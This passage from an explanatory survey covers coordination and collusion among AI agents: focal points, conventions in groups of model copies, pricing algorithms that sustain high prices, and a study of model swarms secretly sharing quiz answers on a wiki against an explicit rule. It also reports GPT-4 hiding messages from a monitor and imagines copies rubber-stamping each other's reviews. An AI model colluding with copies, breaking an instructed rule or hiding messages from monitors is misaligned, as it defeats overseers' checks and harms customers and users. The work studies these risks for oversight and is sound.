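That comparison understates how much the models' reasoning helped. Only the prompts that offered a reward told the models to think thoroughly. When the researchers added this instruction to the plain prompt, agreement by habit fell to 45% for the 14 models that were still available. Those models averaged about 73% agreement when matching was rewarded, so the reward accounts for a gain of nearly 30 percentage points.

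The balance between habit and deliberate matching differs between models. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time by habit and only 79% when they tried to match, while copies of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters went from 37% to 74%. Habit alone also cannot explain how the answers changed. When asked for any positive number, the models mostly chose 7 or 42 and gave 1 in only about 6% of cases, but they gave 1 in 79% of cases when they had to match a partner. The share of answers giving E, the most common letter in English text, rose from 8% to 50%.

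Ballestero and colleagues also had another language model classify the reasoning the models wrote before answering. With a reward for matching, the share of texts that relied on secondary or Schelling salience rose by 68 percentage points. The agreement rate rose much less, which can happen when two copies both look for the obvious answer but find different ones.

Aharon and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions that offer a fixed list of options. They took 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and ran each one 90 times per model, with the options in three different orders. They asked the models either to pick an option or to choose the same one as a partner. (A third instruction, to guess what a partner would pick, is not in the table.) The score is the probability of a match multiplied by the number of options, so random guessing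 scores 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

| Players | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, match | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People matched each other's answers about as often as random guessing would until they tried to match. The models gained much less from trying because they already agreed so often. Each model row pools versions from one family, which are closely related but not copies. Scores fell when the researchers mixed families, and people did clearly better than these mixed groups on the Nottingham questions. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) also found weaker coordination between different models than between instances of the same one.

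Models and people often had different focal points. When people had to match on a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, nearly all chose money, and they scored 4.33. The models tended to choose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below their 2.80 when they were not trying to match. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when asked to pick or guess, whereas many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

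More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and then chose the first option on the list. Choosing the first option doesn't help partners match when they see the options in different orders, as they could in this test, but it would work well for two copies that receive the same list. Telling the Qwen models to answer as a person from Amsterdam or Nottingham did help, raising their matching score from 1.92 to 2.80 on the Amsterdam questions and from 2.14 to 2.31 on the Nottingham ones. The instruction gives both players a common background to reason from, and any prompt that two copies share could do the same.

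### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

A model that knows its partner is a copy could ask itself what it would do in the partner's place. To test whether this helps, Ballestero and colleagues changed the prompt to describe the partner as an identical copy instead of "another LLM". The models then wrote more about rules that single out one answer, but agreement rose by only 1.7 points when they were rewarded for matching and fell by 2.0 points when they were rewarded for differing.

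In Cat and Dog, Hayler and colleagues also told each model that an identical instance of itself was playing the other role. If a model has a consistent idea of what the light naturally means, two copies can use that idea to earn 10.

Coordination got worse instead. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the barrier more than 95% of the time, but now did so only about half the time when the animal was a dog. As Bob, both models also guessed more often instead of taking the safe 0.5 points.

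The approach worked for Gemini 3 Pro, whose fixed code for the light let it coordinate with itself even without a hint that its partner was a copy.

Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the tasks. When two copies answer the same question, any shared habit produces a match. In Cat and Dog, the copies work from different prompts. Alice has to turn an animal into a signal, and Bob has to turn the signal back into an animal. Identical weights don't guarantee that Alice's signal will depend on the animal, or that Bob will decode it correctly. Copies therefore have a greater advantage when they face the same choice with the same information than when their roles differ. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.2 and those that Ballestero and colleagues tested, and a model that reasons better about its copy might avoid GPT-5.2's mistake.

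### How a group settles on a convention

In all these tests the players meet once. Agents that meet repeatedly can also use precedent, and then a convention can spread through a group without anyone proposing it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with the naming game. They ran it with four models, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every group consisted of copies of one model. The standard version works as follows:

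1. The program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a list of ten letters to use as names, in an order shuffled separately for each agent. It also receives a record of its last five games, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points.
3. Each agent chooses a name. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to both records and picks the next pair.

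The prompt doesn't mention a group, and no agent is rewarded for agreement across the group. At first the agents have no records and rarely match. Once a pair matches, both agents tend to repeat the name with their next partners, and each further match spreads it. With three of the four models, the group had settled on one name by the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

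### Collective bias

Some names won much more often than others. When the full alphabet was available, the groups always settled on A, which single agents preferred before their first game. But groups also favoured particular names when single agents had no preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two names, Q and M. In their first game, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. They nearly always repeated the name after a match and switched to their partner's name after a mismatch, so the second choice was still balanced overall. On the third choice, M's share rose to 56.3%.

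The bias appears when agents have mirror-image histories. An agent that played M when its partner played Q, and then played Q when its next partner played M, chose M in the third game with probability 0.848. If the names made no difference, an agent with the reverse history would choose Q just as often, but it did so with probability 0.451. In other-play terms, the policy does not respect the symmetry between the two names, though only after the agent has a history. Each later game then adds to M's lead, because agents meet M more often and succeed with it more often.

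So an overseer could test a single copy, find no preference, and still fail to predict what a group of copies will do.

### Committed minorities

A group that has settled on a name keeps it if left alone, with one exception described below. To test how stable this agreement was, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in full agreement and added agents that always used the other name. Everyone else switched if there were enough of these committed agents. Otherwise, the group ended up in a mixed state. Earlier experiments with people had found a tipping point at about 25% of the group.

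With language models, the tipping point ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. The lowest figure comes from a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, where 2% is one agent. Overturning the name favoured by the model's collective bias always took a larger minority than overturning the other name. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents.

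A precedent that agrees with the model's own bias is therefore hard to change, while a small intervention can overturn one that goes against it. This matters both to an overseer who wants to change a habit in a group of copies by adding a few well-behaved agents and to an attacker who wants to introduce a bad habit.

### The effect of group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended this work to much larger groups, using two names at a time. Running thousands of language models would have cost too much, so they recorded the probability that a model chooses each name after every possible history and simulated agents that follow these probabilities. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

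Playing together in groups of 24 could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. The group's choice also depended on the model. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same tendencies across all four models, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words between which single GPT-4o agents were neutral, the favoured word won in 63%, 72%, 98% and finally 100% of runs as the group grew. In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can carry either word to victory. In a large group such accidents cancel out, and the bias in the agents' responses decides the outcome. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with the equation

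dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after it meets an agent in state j. The first term counts agents that leave state k and the second counts agents that enter it. The equation contains no chance events, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

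The outcome became certain at a group size of two for one pair of words with Llama, but only at around 10,000 for another pair with Qwen. Group size can also change which word the agents choose. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Large Llama groups sometimes failed to settle on either word, as with "old" and "young".

These agents only choose between two words, so the exact thresholds will not apply to agents that write to each other and work on real tasks. But an overseer who has tested a small group can't assume that a large one will adopt the same convention. The overseer could at least simulate the larger group before deploying it, given access to the model's probabilities.

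## When does coordination between AI agents become collusion?

A group of copies that settles on the letter A in the naming game harms nobody. If the same copies settled on approving one another's work without reading it, they would get there in much the same way, but their overseer would lose the check that the reviews provide. According to *Back-fire Risks*, a lesson in the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. Both draw on the same skills. Agents cooperate better if they can commit to a plan, predict what others will do and punish those who break a rule, but they can also use these skills to threaten or manipulate people.

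### Failed coordination and unwanted coordination

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination.* People want the agents to cooperate and the agents share a goal, but their actions don't fit together.
- *Conflict.* People want the agents to cooperate, but the agents' goals differ, and they end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
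- *Collusion.* The agents cooperate where people don't want them to.

Zero-shot coordination research deals with miscoordination. As an example, Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance and Indian drivers to the left. The two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

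Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse. They list seven factors that can lead to failures: private information, the network of links between agents, selection pressures, feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and security weaknesses.

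Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often against a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues use the broader idea of unwanted cooperation, partly because it is hard to say that a simple trading program intends anything. Their definition also covers agents that have no reason to compete, such as two copies of an agent with the same goal. Firms that fix prices, by contrast, are each tempted to undercut the others.

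### Changing only the overseer's payoff

The word "unwanted" does not specify who must object. Suppose two copies of a model review a software change, and each copy either passes it or holds it for a person to check. Their reward depends only on their two decisions. The table gives invented payoffs for the copies, and for the overseer when the change is sound and when it is faulty.

| Copy A | Copy B | Each copy | Overseer, sound change | Overseer, faulty change |
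|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 2 | 5 | −10 |
| Pass | Hold | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Hold | Pass | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Hold | Hold | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The copies do best if both pass the change, and neither can gain by switching alone. The overseer's two columns differ only in the payoff for this outcome. The overseer gets 5 and has a good team if the change is sound, but loses 10 from the same two actions if it is faulty. The log would look identical in both cases. The copies' score in a coordination test would also be the same, because a Dec-POMDP includes only the team's reward.

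If the copies pass everything and a share p of the changes is faulty, the overseer's average payoff is

5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

This is better than holding every change, which is worth 0, as long as fewer than a third of the changes are faulty. So the same habit could help or hurt a firm, depending on how careful its programmers are.

Whether coordination counts as collusion depends on what the overseer permitted as well as on the harm it causes. Suppose the overseer told the copies to judge each change independently, but each approves everything because it expects the other to do so. Even if every change happens to be sound and the firm loses nothing, the copies have colluded, because they coordinated their approvals when the overseer had asked for independent judgments.

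An owner's permission doesn't settle whether coordination is collusion either. If the pricing agents of two petrol stations keep prices high, both owners may be pleased and would give the result a positive number in the table, while the drivers who buy the petrol would give it a negative one. Whether this is collusion depends on whether the drivers' interests count, and competition law exists largely to protect those interests.

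### Agreement, expectation and coincidence

Suppose both stations raise their prices by five cents on the same morning. This could have happened in several ways:

- *Explicit agreement.* The owners arranged it by phone.
- *Tacit coordination.* The owners have never spoken, but each keeps its price up because it expects the other to do the same, and to respond if it doesn't.
- *Parallel behaviour.* Wholesale prices went up overnight, and each station would have charged the same if the other had closed.

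Prices alone can't distinguish these cases. One way to recognise parallel behaviour is to change what one station does and see whether the other reacts. Competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, which leave messages or witnesses.

These distinctions are harder to apply to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may break down when agents communicate in ways that people don't recognise. They describe a 2024 test by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 had to hide a message in innocent-looking text. It got the message past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5.

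Agents' choices can also match without any message, because they have a common cause. For copies, that cause is their shared weights. If two copies pass the same faulty change, they may have coordinated, or they may both have missed the fault. The overseer loses 10 either way, but telling copies not to coordinate doesn't help them catch faults they both miss.

### How pricing programs come to charge high prices

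Economists have studied these questions most closely in markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that each pay 1 to supply a unit and choose one of 15 prices in every period. The firm with the lower price sells more, but the other keeps some customers. If both firms considered only the current period, they would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93.

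Under the study's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at the monopoly price earns 0.412 in that period, so each has a reason to cut. But suppose the rival responds to any cut by charging the competitive price for ever. If δ is the discount factor, keeping the price high pays when

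0.337 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.412 + δ × 0.223 / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is above about 0.4. The firms in the study had a δ of 0.95, so a credible threat of this kind would have been more than enough to keep prices high.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of last prices s and every next price a, or 3,375 entries in all. An entry estimates the total profit from charging a after s, and the program updates it after each period:

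new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q after s′)

Here α is the learning rate and s′ is the new pair of prices. A program first chooses prices at random, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest entry. It starts with no knowledge of the market, sends no messages and has no instruction to collude.

After training, the programs' profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, which they regard as essential to collusion because economists use the term for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts, not for high prices alone.

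High prices alone don't show that programs are colluding. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory restricted their output, and so raised prices, even more than programs with memory. A program that can't remember a price cut can't punish it, so those high prices may have come from poor learning. The programs of Calvano and colleagues behaved more as the theory of collusion predicts. Their profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16% when δ, the weight they gave to future profits, fell to 0.35 and future punishment mattered little.

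### Do high prices survive a new rival?

Calvano and colleagues also paired trained programs with rivals from other training runs and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, turned this into a proper cross-play test by switching learning off. They noted that computer scientists call the problem zero-shot coordination. Their programs, which chose from 20 prices, made 70% to 87% of the possible extra profit with their training partners. When paired with a rival from a run that differed only in its random seed, they fell back to the competitive level on average, and playing longer didn't help. With rivals whose costs differed from the training partner's, the profit gain fell by 72% on average.

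Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) found the same result in a much larger test. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the original 15-price market and measured price instead of profit. Prices were 67% of the way to the monopoly level when programs played their training partners, but only 13% when they played rivals from other runs. Even programs that had learned the same high price with their own partners failed to keep it when the researchers mixed the pairs.

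Like self-play teams in Hanabi, each pair of pricing programs has a private convention for how to respond to every combination of prices. Two pairs may charge the same price but react differently to a price cut, so the outcome can be hard to predict when a program faces an unfamiliar rival.

High prices did persist when the rival changed in one version of the experiment. Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, which forced it to learn a simpler policy. Its profit gain was almost the same with a rival from another run as with its training partner, although the gain was high only in markets with higher costs. But a program that can't see its rival's price can't punish the rival for cutting it, so these high prices were not collusion by the economists' definition, even though customers would still have paid them.

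Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore worry about what happens before pricing programs reach the market. Rival firms could end up with compatible programs even if they share only general design ideas, as Treutlein and colleagues wanted designers of cooperative agents to do.

### Is anyone being punished?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also doubt that the original programs punish each other. They reproduced the reaction to a forced price cut, then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it had after the forced cut. In 914 pairs, the two programs ended up at the same prices whatever prices they started from. Such a pair returns to its high prices after any disturbance, so its return after a price cut isn't evidence that the programs threaten to punish cuts.

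Each program then faced an opponent that really did punish undercutting. The opponent charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut it within four periods.

They also calculated the most profitable reply to each program's fixed policy. A single price cut followed by a return to normal lost money in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the earlier findings. But the best plan would have earned 17.5% more on average than the programs were making, or 10.4% more in five pairs that trained under conditions closer to the original ones. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found the better plan.

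The finding applies to one simple kind of program in one simulated market. The programs do harm customers in that market, but the evidence of punishment is weak, so whether they collude depends on whether collusion is defined by harm or by punishment.

A change of rival does not always protect customers, either. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) modeled each firm as choosing a trained program and how fast it would keep learning. The programs then met new rivals for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When the firms had equal costs, some stable choices brought profits roughly 50% or 70% of the way to the monopoly level. When one firm had lower costs, it did better by competing, and the collusion faded. Programs that had trained together, or started from identical random settings, could exceed 80% with little or no further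 learning. Firms that bought copies of the same program might therefore avoid the breakdown in collusion that separately trained rivals face.

Critics have questioned whether these experiments resemble real markets. A typical run in the study by Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. Firms could train their programs in a simulation instead, but the programs would then face unfamiliar rivals in the real market. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) adds that many studies ignore the high cost to a firm of experimenting with random prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

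### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no such training because its pretraining text already covers competition and price wars. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether collusion persists when the sellers differ. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, saw their own sales and profits but not the demand formula. The prompt made an agent "patient" by telling it to maximise profit over a long period.

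| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that considers only short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that still learns | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that no longer learns | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
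| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices. For example, the Q-learning programs could not follow the language model's attempts to signal a higher price. But a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) also supports the view that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion, so a regulator can't rely on variety among sellers alone to prevent it.

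Keppo and colleagues make no claim about why the prices rose, and they don't treat the agents' written reasoning as an explanation, though it often mentioned avoiding price wars. They argue that the high prices themselves harm customers, and that authorities also judge human firms by their conduct. This is a sensible basis for policy, but it doesn't distinguish coordination from parallel behaviour. Two copies with the same prompt might choose the same high price without either taking account of the other. The results for mixed pairs make this less likely to be the full explanation, because a patient agent's prices depended on its rival.

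Sellers can also coordinate on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided a market by specialising in different products, without messaging each other.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Luo and colleagues used prompts similar to those of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, whose original models were no longer available. With no history of earlier play, GPT-5 mini mostly charged the competitive price, and GPT-5 nano did so almost regardless of its opponent. But when GPT-5 mini's prompt included a record of past games with a partner that cooperated but retaliated, two versions of the agent with different histories and instructions each earned close to the monopoly profit, whether paired with a copy of itself or with the other version. The game had only four prices and 50 rounds, and both versions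 used the same model, so the result shows that collusion can survive a difference in history but doesn't show whether it can arise between models from different developers.

Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that their main results carried over to GPT-5 mini. The two studies used different prompts and markets, and either difference could explain the disagreement. If small changes in the prompt matter this much, a firm can't infer from a published test how its own agent will behave. Prompts can also help prevent collusion, since the GPT-5 mini agents in Keppo and colleagues' study responded to an explicit instruction to avoid it.

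Language-model pricing is too recent for much public market data, but data exist for older pricing programs. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing programs raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations. In the version published in 2024, according to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted such programs. That pattern is hard to explain by rising costs alone and suggests that the programs were responding to one another. But as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out, market data show only how one group of programs behaves together. An investigator would have to test a program with a different rival to find out whether it would punish a price cut or has simply never encountered one.

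## Does collusion grow with the number of copies?

In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, prices fell almost to the competitive level once five sellers shared the market. Prices stay high only if nearly every seller keeps them up, so each extra seller can undermine the collusion by charging less. By contrast, a copy that lacks a forbidden answer needs only one other copy to supply it. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) measured how this kind of collusion changes as a *swarm*, a group of agents running at the same time, grows from 2 copies of a model to 128.

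### A quiz and a wiki without an index

All the copies take the same quiz, which has four questions, one per round. Each question asks what share of workers in a US state have construction jobs. The program makes up the answers, so no model can know them from training. Each copy has private notes. Half the copies have notes with the answers to questions 1 and 3, and the rest have notes with the answers to questions 2 and 4. So in every round, half the copies are *holders* of the answer and the other half are *seekers*.

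The prompt describes the quiz as an individual evaluation and forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's. It also mentions a public wiki that anyone taking the quiz can edit. It doesn't mention that the other players are copies of the same model or suggest any page titles. The wiki has no search function, page list or record of recent changes, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, all the copies first have the option to add text to one page, then the option to read one page, and then they answer. A seeker finds the answer only if it chooses the same title as a holder that posted it, so the copies need a focal point.

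In one game with four copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the first question was about Kansas. Both holders wrote 9.1 on a page whose title restated the question. One seeker chose the same title, read the page and answered 9.1. The other seeker looked for a page titled "Kansas", found nothing and guessed.

Tan and colleagues define the collusion rate as

Collusion rate = uses / chances

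A chance is one seeker in one round. A chance counts as a use if the seeker answers correctly after reading a page where another copy wrote the answer. The game above had 8 chances over its four rounds, and 2 of them were uses, so its rate was 25%.

The researchers first scored each game by whether it contained any collusion, but larger games offer more chances to collude, which raises that score. For Qwen3-8B, 28% of games with 2 copies contained collusion, compared with 99% of games with 16 copies, which have eight times as many chances. Counting instances of collusion per chance removes this effect.

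### Larger swarms collude more

Tan and colleagues ran five open models at every swarm size, playing 100 games at each size up to 64 copies and 50 games at 128. The table shows the collusion rates as percentages.

| Model | 2 copies | 8 copies | 32 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.0 | 34.1 | 41.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2 | 49.2 | 70.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.5 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 42.2 |
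| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.5 | 61.8 | 80.4 | 93.2 |
| Average | 17 | 33 | 46 | 56 |

Every model colluded more with 128 copies than with 2, but the rates at 128 copies ranged from 13% to 93%. The four Qwen3 models differed mainly in how often holders posted their answers: in 86% to 96% of rounds with the 4B and 8B models, 40% to 46% with the 14B model, and 3% to 7% with the 32B model. When Qwen3-8B's seekers saw an answer, they used it 98% to 99% of the time, although the prompt had forbidden using it.

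Larger swarms help because a seeker needs only one holder to have posted on the page it opens. If each holder has done so with probability π, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of h holders has is

1 − (1 − π)^h

With π = 0.3, this chance is 0.30 for one holder, 0.51 for two and 0.94 for eight. The average over all seekers rises more slowly because some seekers open only pages that holders never use. If π is 0.3 for 60% of seekers and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.18 for one holder and cannot exceed 0.60.

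Adding copies makes collusion easier when any one partner is enough, but harder when the plan needs all of them. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where a team succeeds only if all N agents choose the same target in the same step. If each agent chooses target k with probability pₖ, the team succeeds with probability Σₖ pₖᴺ. With two targets chosen 60% and 40% of the time, two agents succeed in 52% of cases and ten agents in about 0.6%.

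In the quiz, collusion also rose with the number of holders when each copy had only one answer in its notes. But the rest of the notes affected which titles the copies chose. Each copy's notes also listed two states that the quiz never asked about. When Tan and colleagues removed one of these from the notes of Qwen3-8B pairs, the most common title's share of choices rose from 46.5% to 61.5%. An overseer who tests copies with notes that differ slightly from those they will have in deployment could therefore misjudge how easily they will settle on the same title.

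Unlike most real wikis, this one did not list its pages, which made it harder to use. The study also covers just one kind of quiz, and none of the five models has more than 32 billion parameters, so it is not known how collusion grows in large swarms of stronger models.

### The rule against sharing

Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in swarms of 16, with and without the rule in the prompt. The table lists the models by accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and short reasoning. All figures are percentages.

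| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Collusion rate, with rule | Collusion rate, without rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.5 | 38.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 61.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.3 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 73.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.8 | 3.1 | 20.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.8 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.2 | 21.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.8 | 2.3 | 24.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
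| GLM-5.3 Flash | 83.7 | 29.6 | 36.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.9 | 6.9 | 43.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1 | 0.0 | 55.2 |

The rule against sharing answers lowered the collusion rate in 8 of the 14 models, but most of them still colluded. In Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120B, the rate was higher with the rule than without it. Mentioning answer sharing, even to forbid it, may have made these two models more likely to do it, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

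Without the rule, the prompt doesn't forbid the copies from helping each other, so the last column measures ordinary cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best at this. Its copies settled on one title and posted every answer in their notes. With the rule in the prompt, they never colluded. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki with or without the rule, so their zeros don't show whether they were able to coordinate.

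More capable models did not collude more. Without the rule, Tan and colleagues found no clear trend with MMLU-Pro accuracy. With the rule, the collusion rate fell as accuracy rose, but this trend depends on the four Claude models. The comparison between models is also rough because they ran on different hosts. A lower-precision version of Qwen3-32B on a second host colluded in 9.2% of chances under the rule, three times the rate in the table.

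The rule bans both sharing answers and using them, and Tan and colleagues tested each ban separately in pairs. When the prompt banned only sharing answers, Claude Opus 4.6 never posted. When it banned only using them, holders posted 57% of their answers and the collusion rate was 5%, compared with 25% with no rule. Neither ban made a difference to Gemma 3 27B. For Qwen3-8B, the ban on sharing changed which titles the copies chose, but not how often they posted.

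### Mixing two models

Copies of one model meet because they tend to choose the same titles. About half of Qwen3-8B's titles were the state's name followed by "construction occupation share". Gemma 3 27B never used that title, and about three quarters of its titles ended in "Construction Employment Share". Titles on this wiki are case-sensitive, so the difference in capitalization alone would prevent a match.

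Applied to page titles, the agreement rate that Ballestero and colleagues used gives the chance that two copies choose the same title. That chance is 0.30 for two Qwen3-8B copies and 0.64 for two Gemma copies, but only 0.054 for one copy of each.

If a share x of a swarm is Gemma, two copies drawn at random match with probability

f(x) = (1 − x)² × 0.30 + 2x(1 − x) × 0.054 + x² × 0.64

For an even mix, x = ½ and

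f(½) = 0.075 + 0.027 + 0.160 = 0.262

The average for the two unmixed swarms is (0.30 + 0.64)/2 = 0.47, so mixing removes nearly half of the matches. In general, the loss is

x(1 − x) × Σₜ (pₜ(Qwen) − pₜ(Gemma))²

Here pₜ is the share of a model's titles that equal t. The loss is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. A mix can match as often as the weighted average of its unmixed swarms only if each title has the same share in both models.

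Collusion fell by less than the matches did, because each seeker could still find holders of its own model. In an even mix of 8 copies, the Qwen seekers colluded in 39.8% of chances and the Gemma seekers in 49.8%. In swarms of four copies of a single model, Qwen colluded in 36.9% of chances and Gemma in 52.0%. So each model behaved much as if the other were absent, and mixing mainly split one swarm into two smaller ones.

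That makes the benefit of mixing shrink as swarms grow. The even mix colluded 15 percentage points less than the average of the two unmixed swarms with 4 copies, 11 points less with 8 and 6 points less with 16. With 16 copies, its collusion rate was 59.8%, slightly above the 58.4% of Qwen3-8B alone, so a firm that could choose either model would have gained nothing by adding Gemma. Three-way mixes that also included Qwen3-4B colluded 9 to 16 points less than the average of their unmixed swarms.

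Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different titles. Qwen3-32B chose the same title as Gemma with probability 0.45, but the same title as another copy of itself with probability only 0.36. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which are from the same family, matched each other with probability 0.027.

### Predicting a swarm from pairs

Testing a swarm of 128 copies takes far more compute than testing two, so Tan and colleagues tried to predict a large swarm's collusion rate from pairs. They measured how often holders in pairs post under the title a seeker reads (π) and how often a seeker uses an answer it finds (u). If copies act independently and none of them posts guesses, the predicted rate is u times the average of 1 − (1 − π)^h over all seekers.

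Guesses complicate this, because some seekers post made-up numbers that mislead others. Suppose there are two holders, with π = 0.3 and u = 0.8. Without guesses, a seeker uses the true answer with probability 0.8 × 0.51 = 0.408. Now suppose a third copy posts a guess on the same page half the time.

- If there is no guess, the seeker sees and uses the answer as before. This contributes 0.5 × 0.408 = 0.204.
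- If there is a guess, the method assumes that the seeker picks one of the numbers on the page at random. One holder has posted with probability 0.42, and then half the numbers are right. Both have posted with probability 0.09, and then two thirds are right. This contributes 0.5 × (0.42 × ½ + 0.09 × ⅔) = 0.135.

The total is 0.339. Ignoring guesses would have made the prediction up to 34 points too high for Qwen3-14B, whose seekers often guess.

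The prediction's median error was about 1.3 percentage points across 50 swarms of up to 16 copies, some with more than one model. The table shows, in per cent, how accurate the prediction was for single-model swarms of 16 and 128 copies.

| Model | Predicted, 16 | Measured, 16 | Predicted, 128 | Measured, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.3 | 38.4 | 38.1 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 58.4 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
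| Qwen3-14B | 31.3 | 22.0 | 45.3 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.3 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 93.2 |

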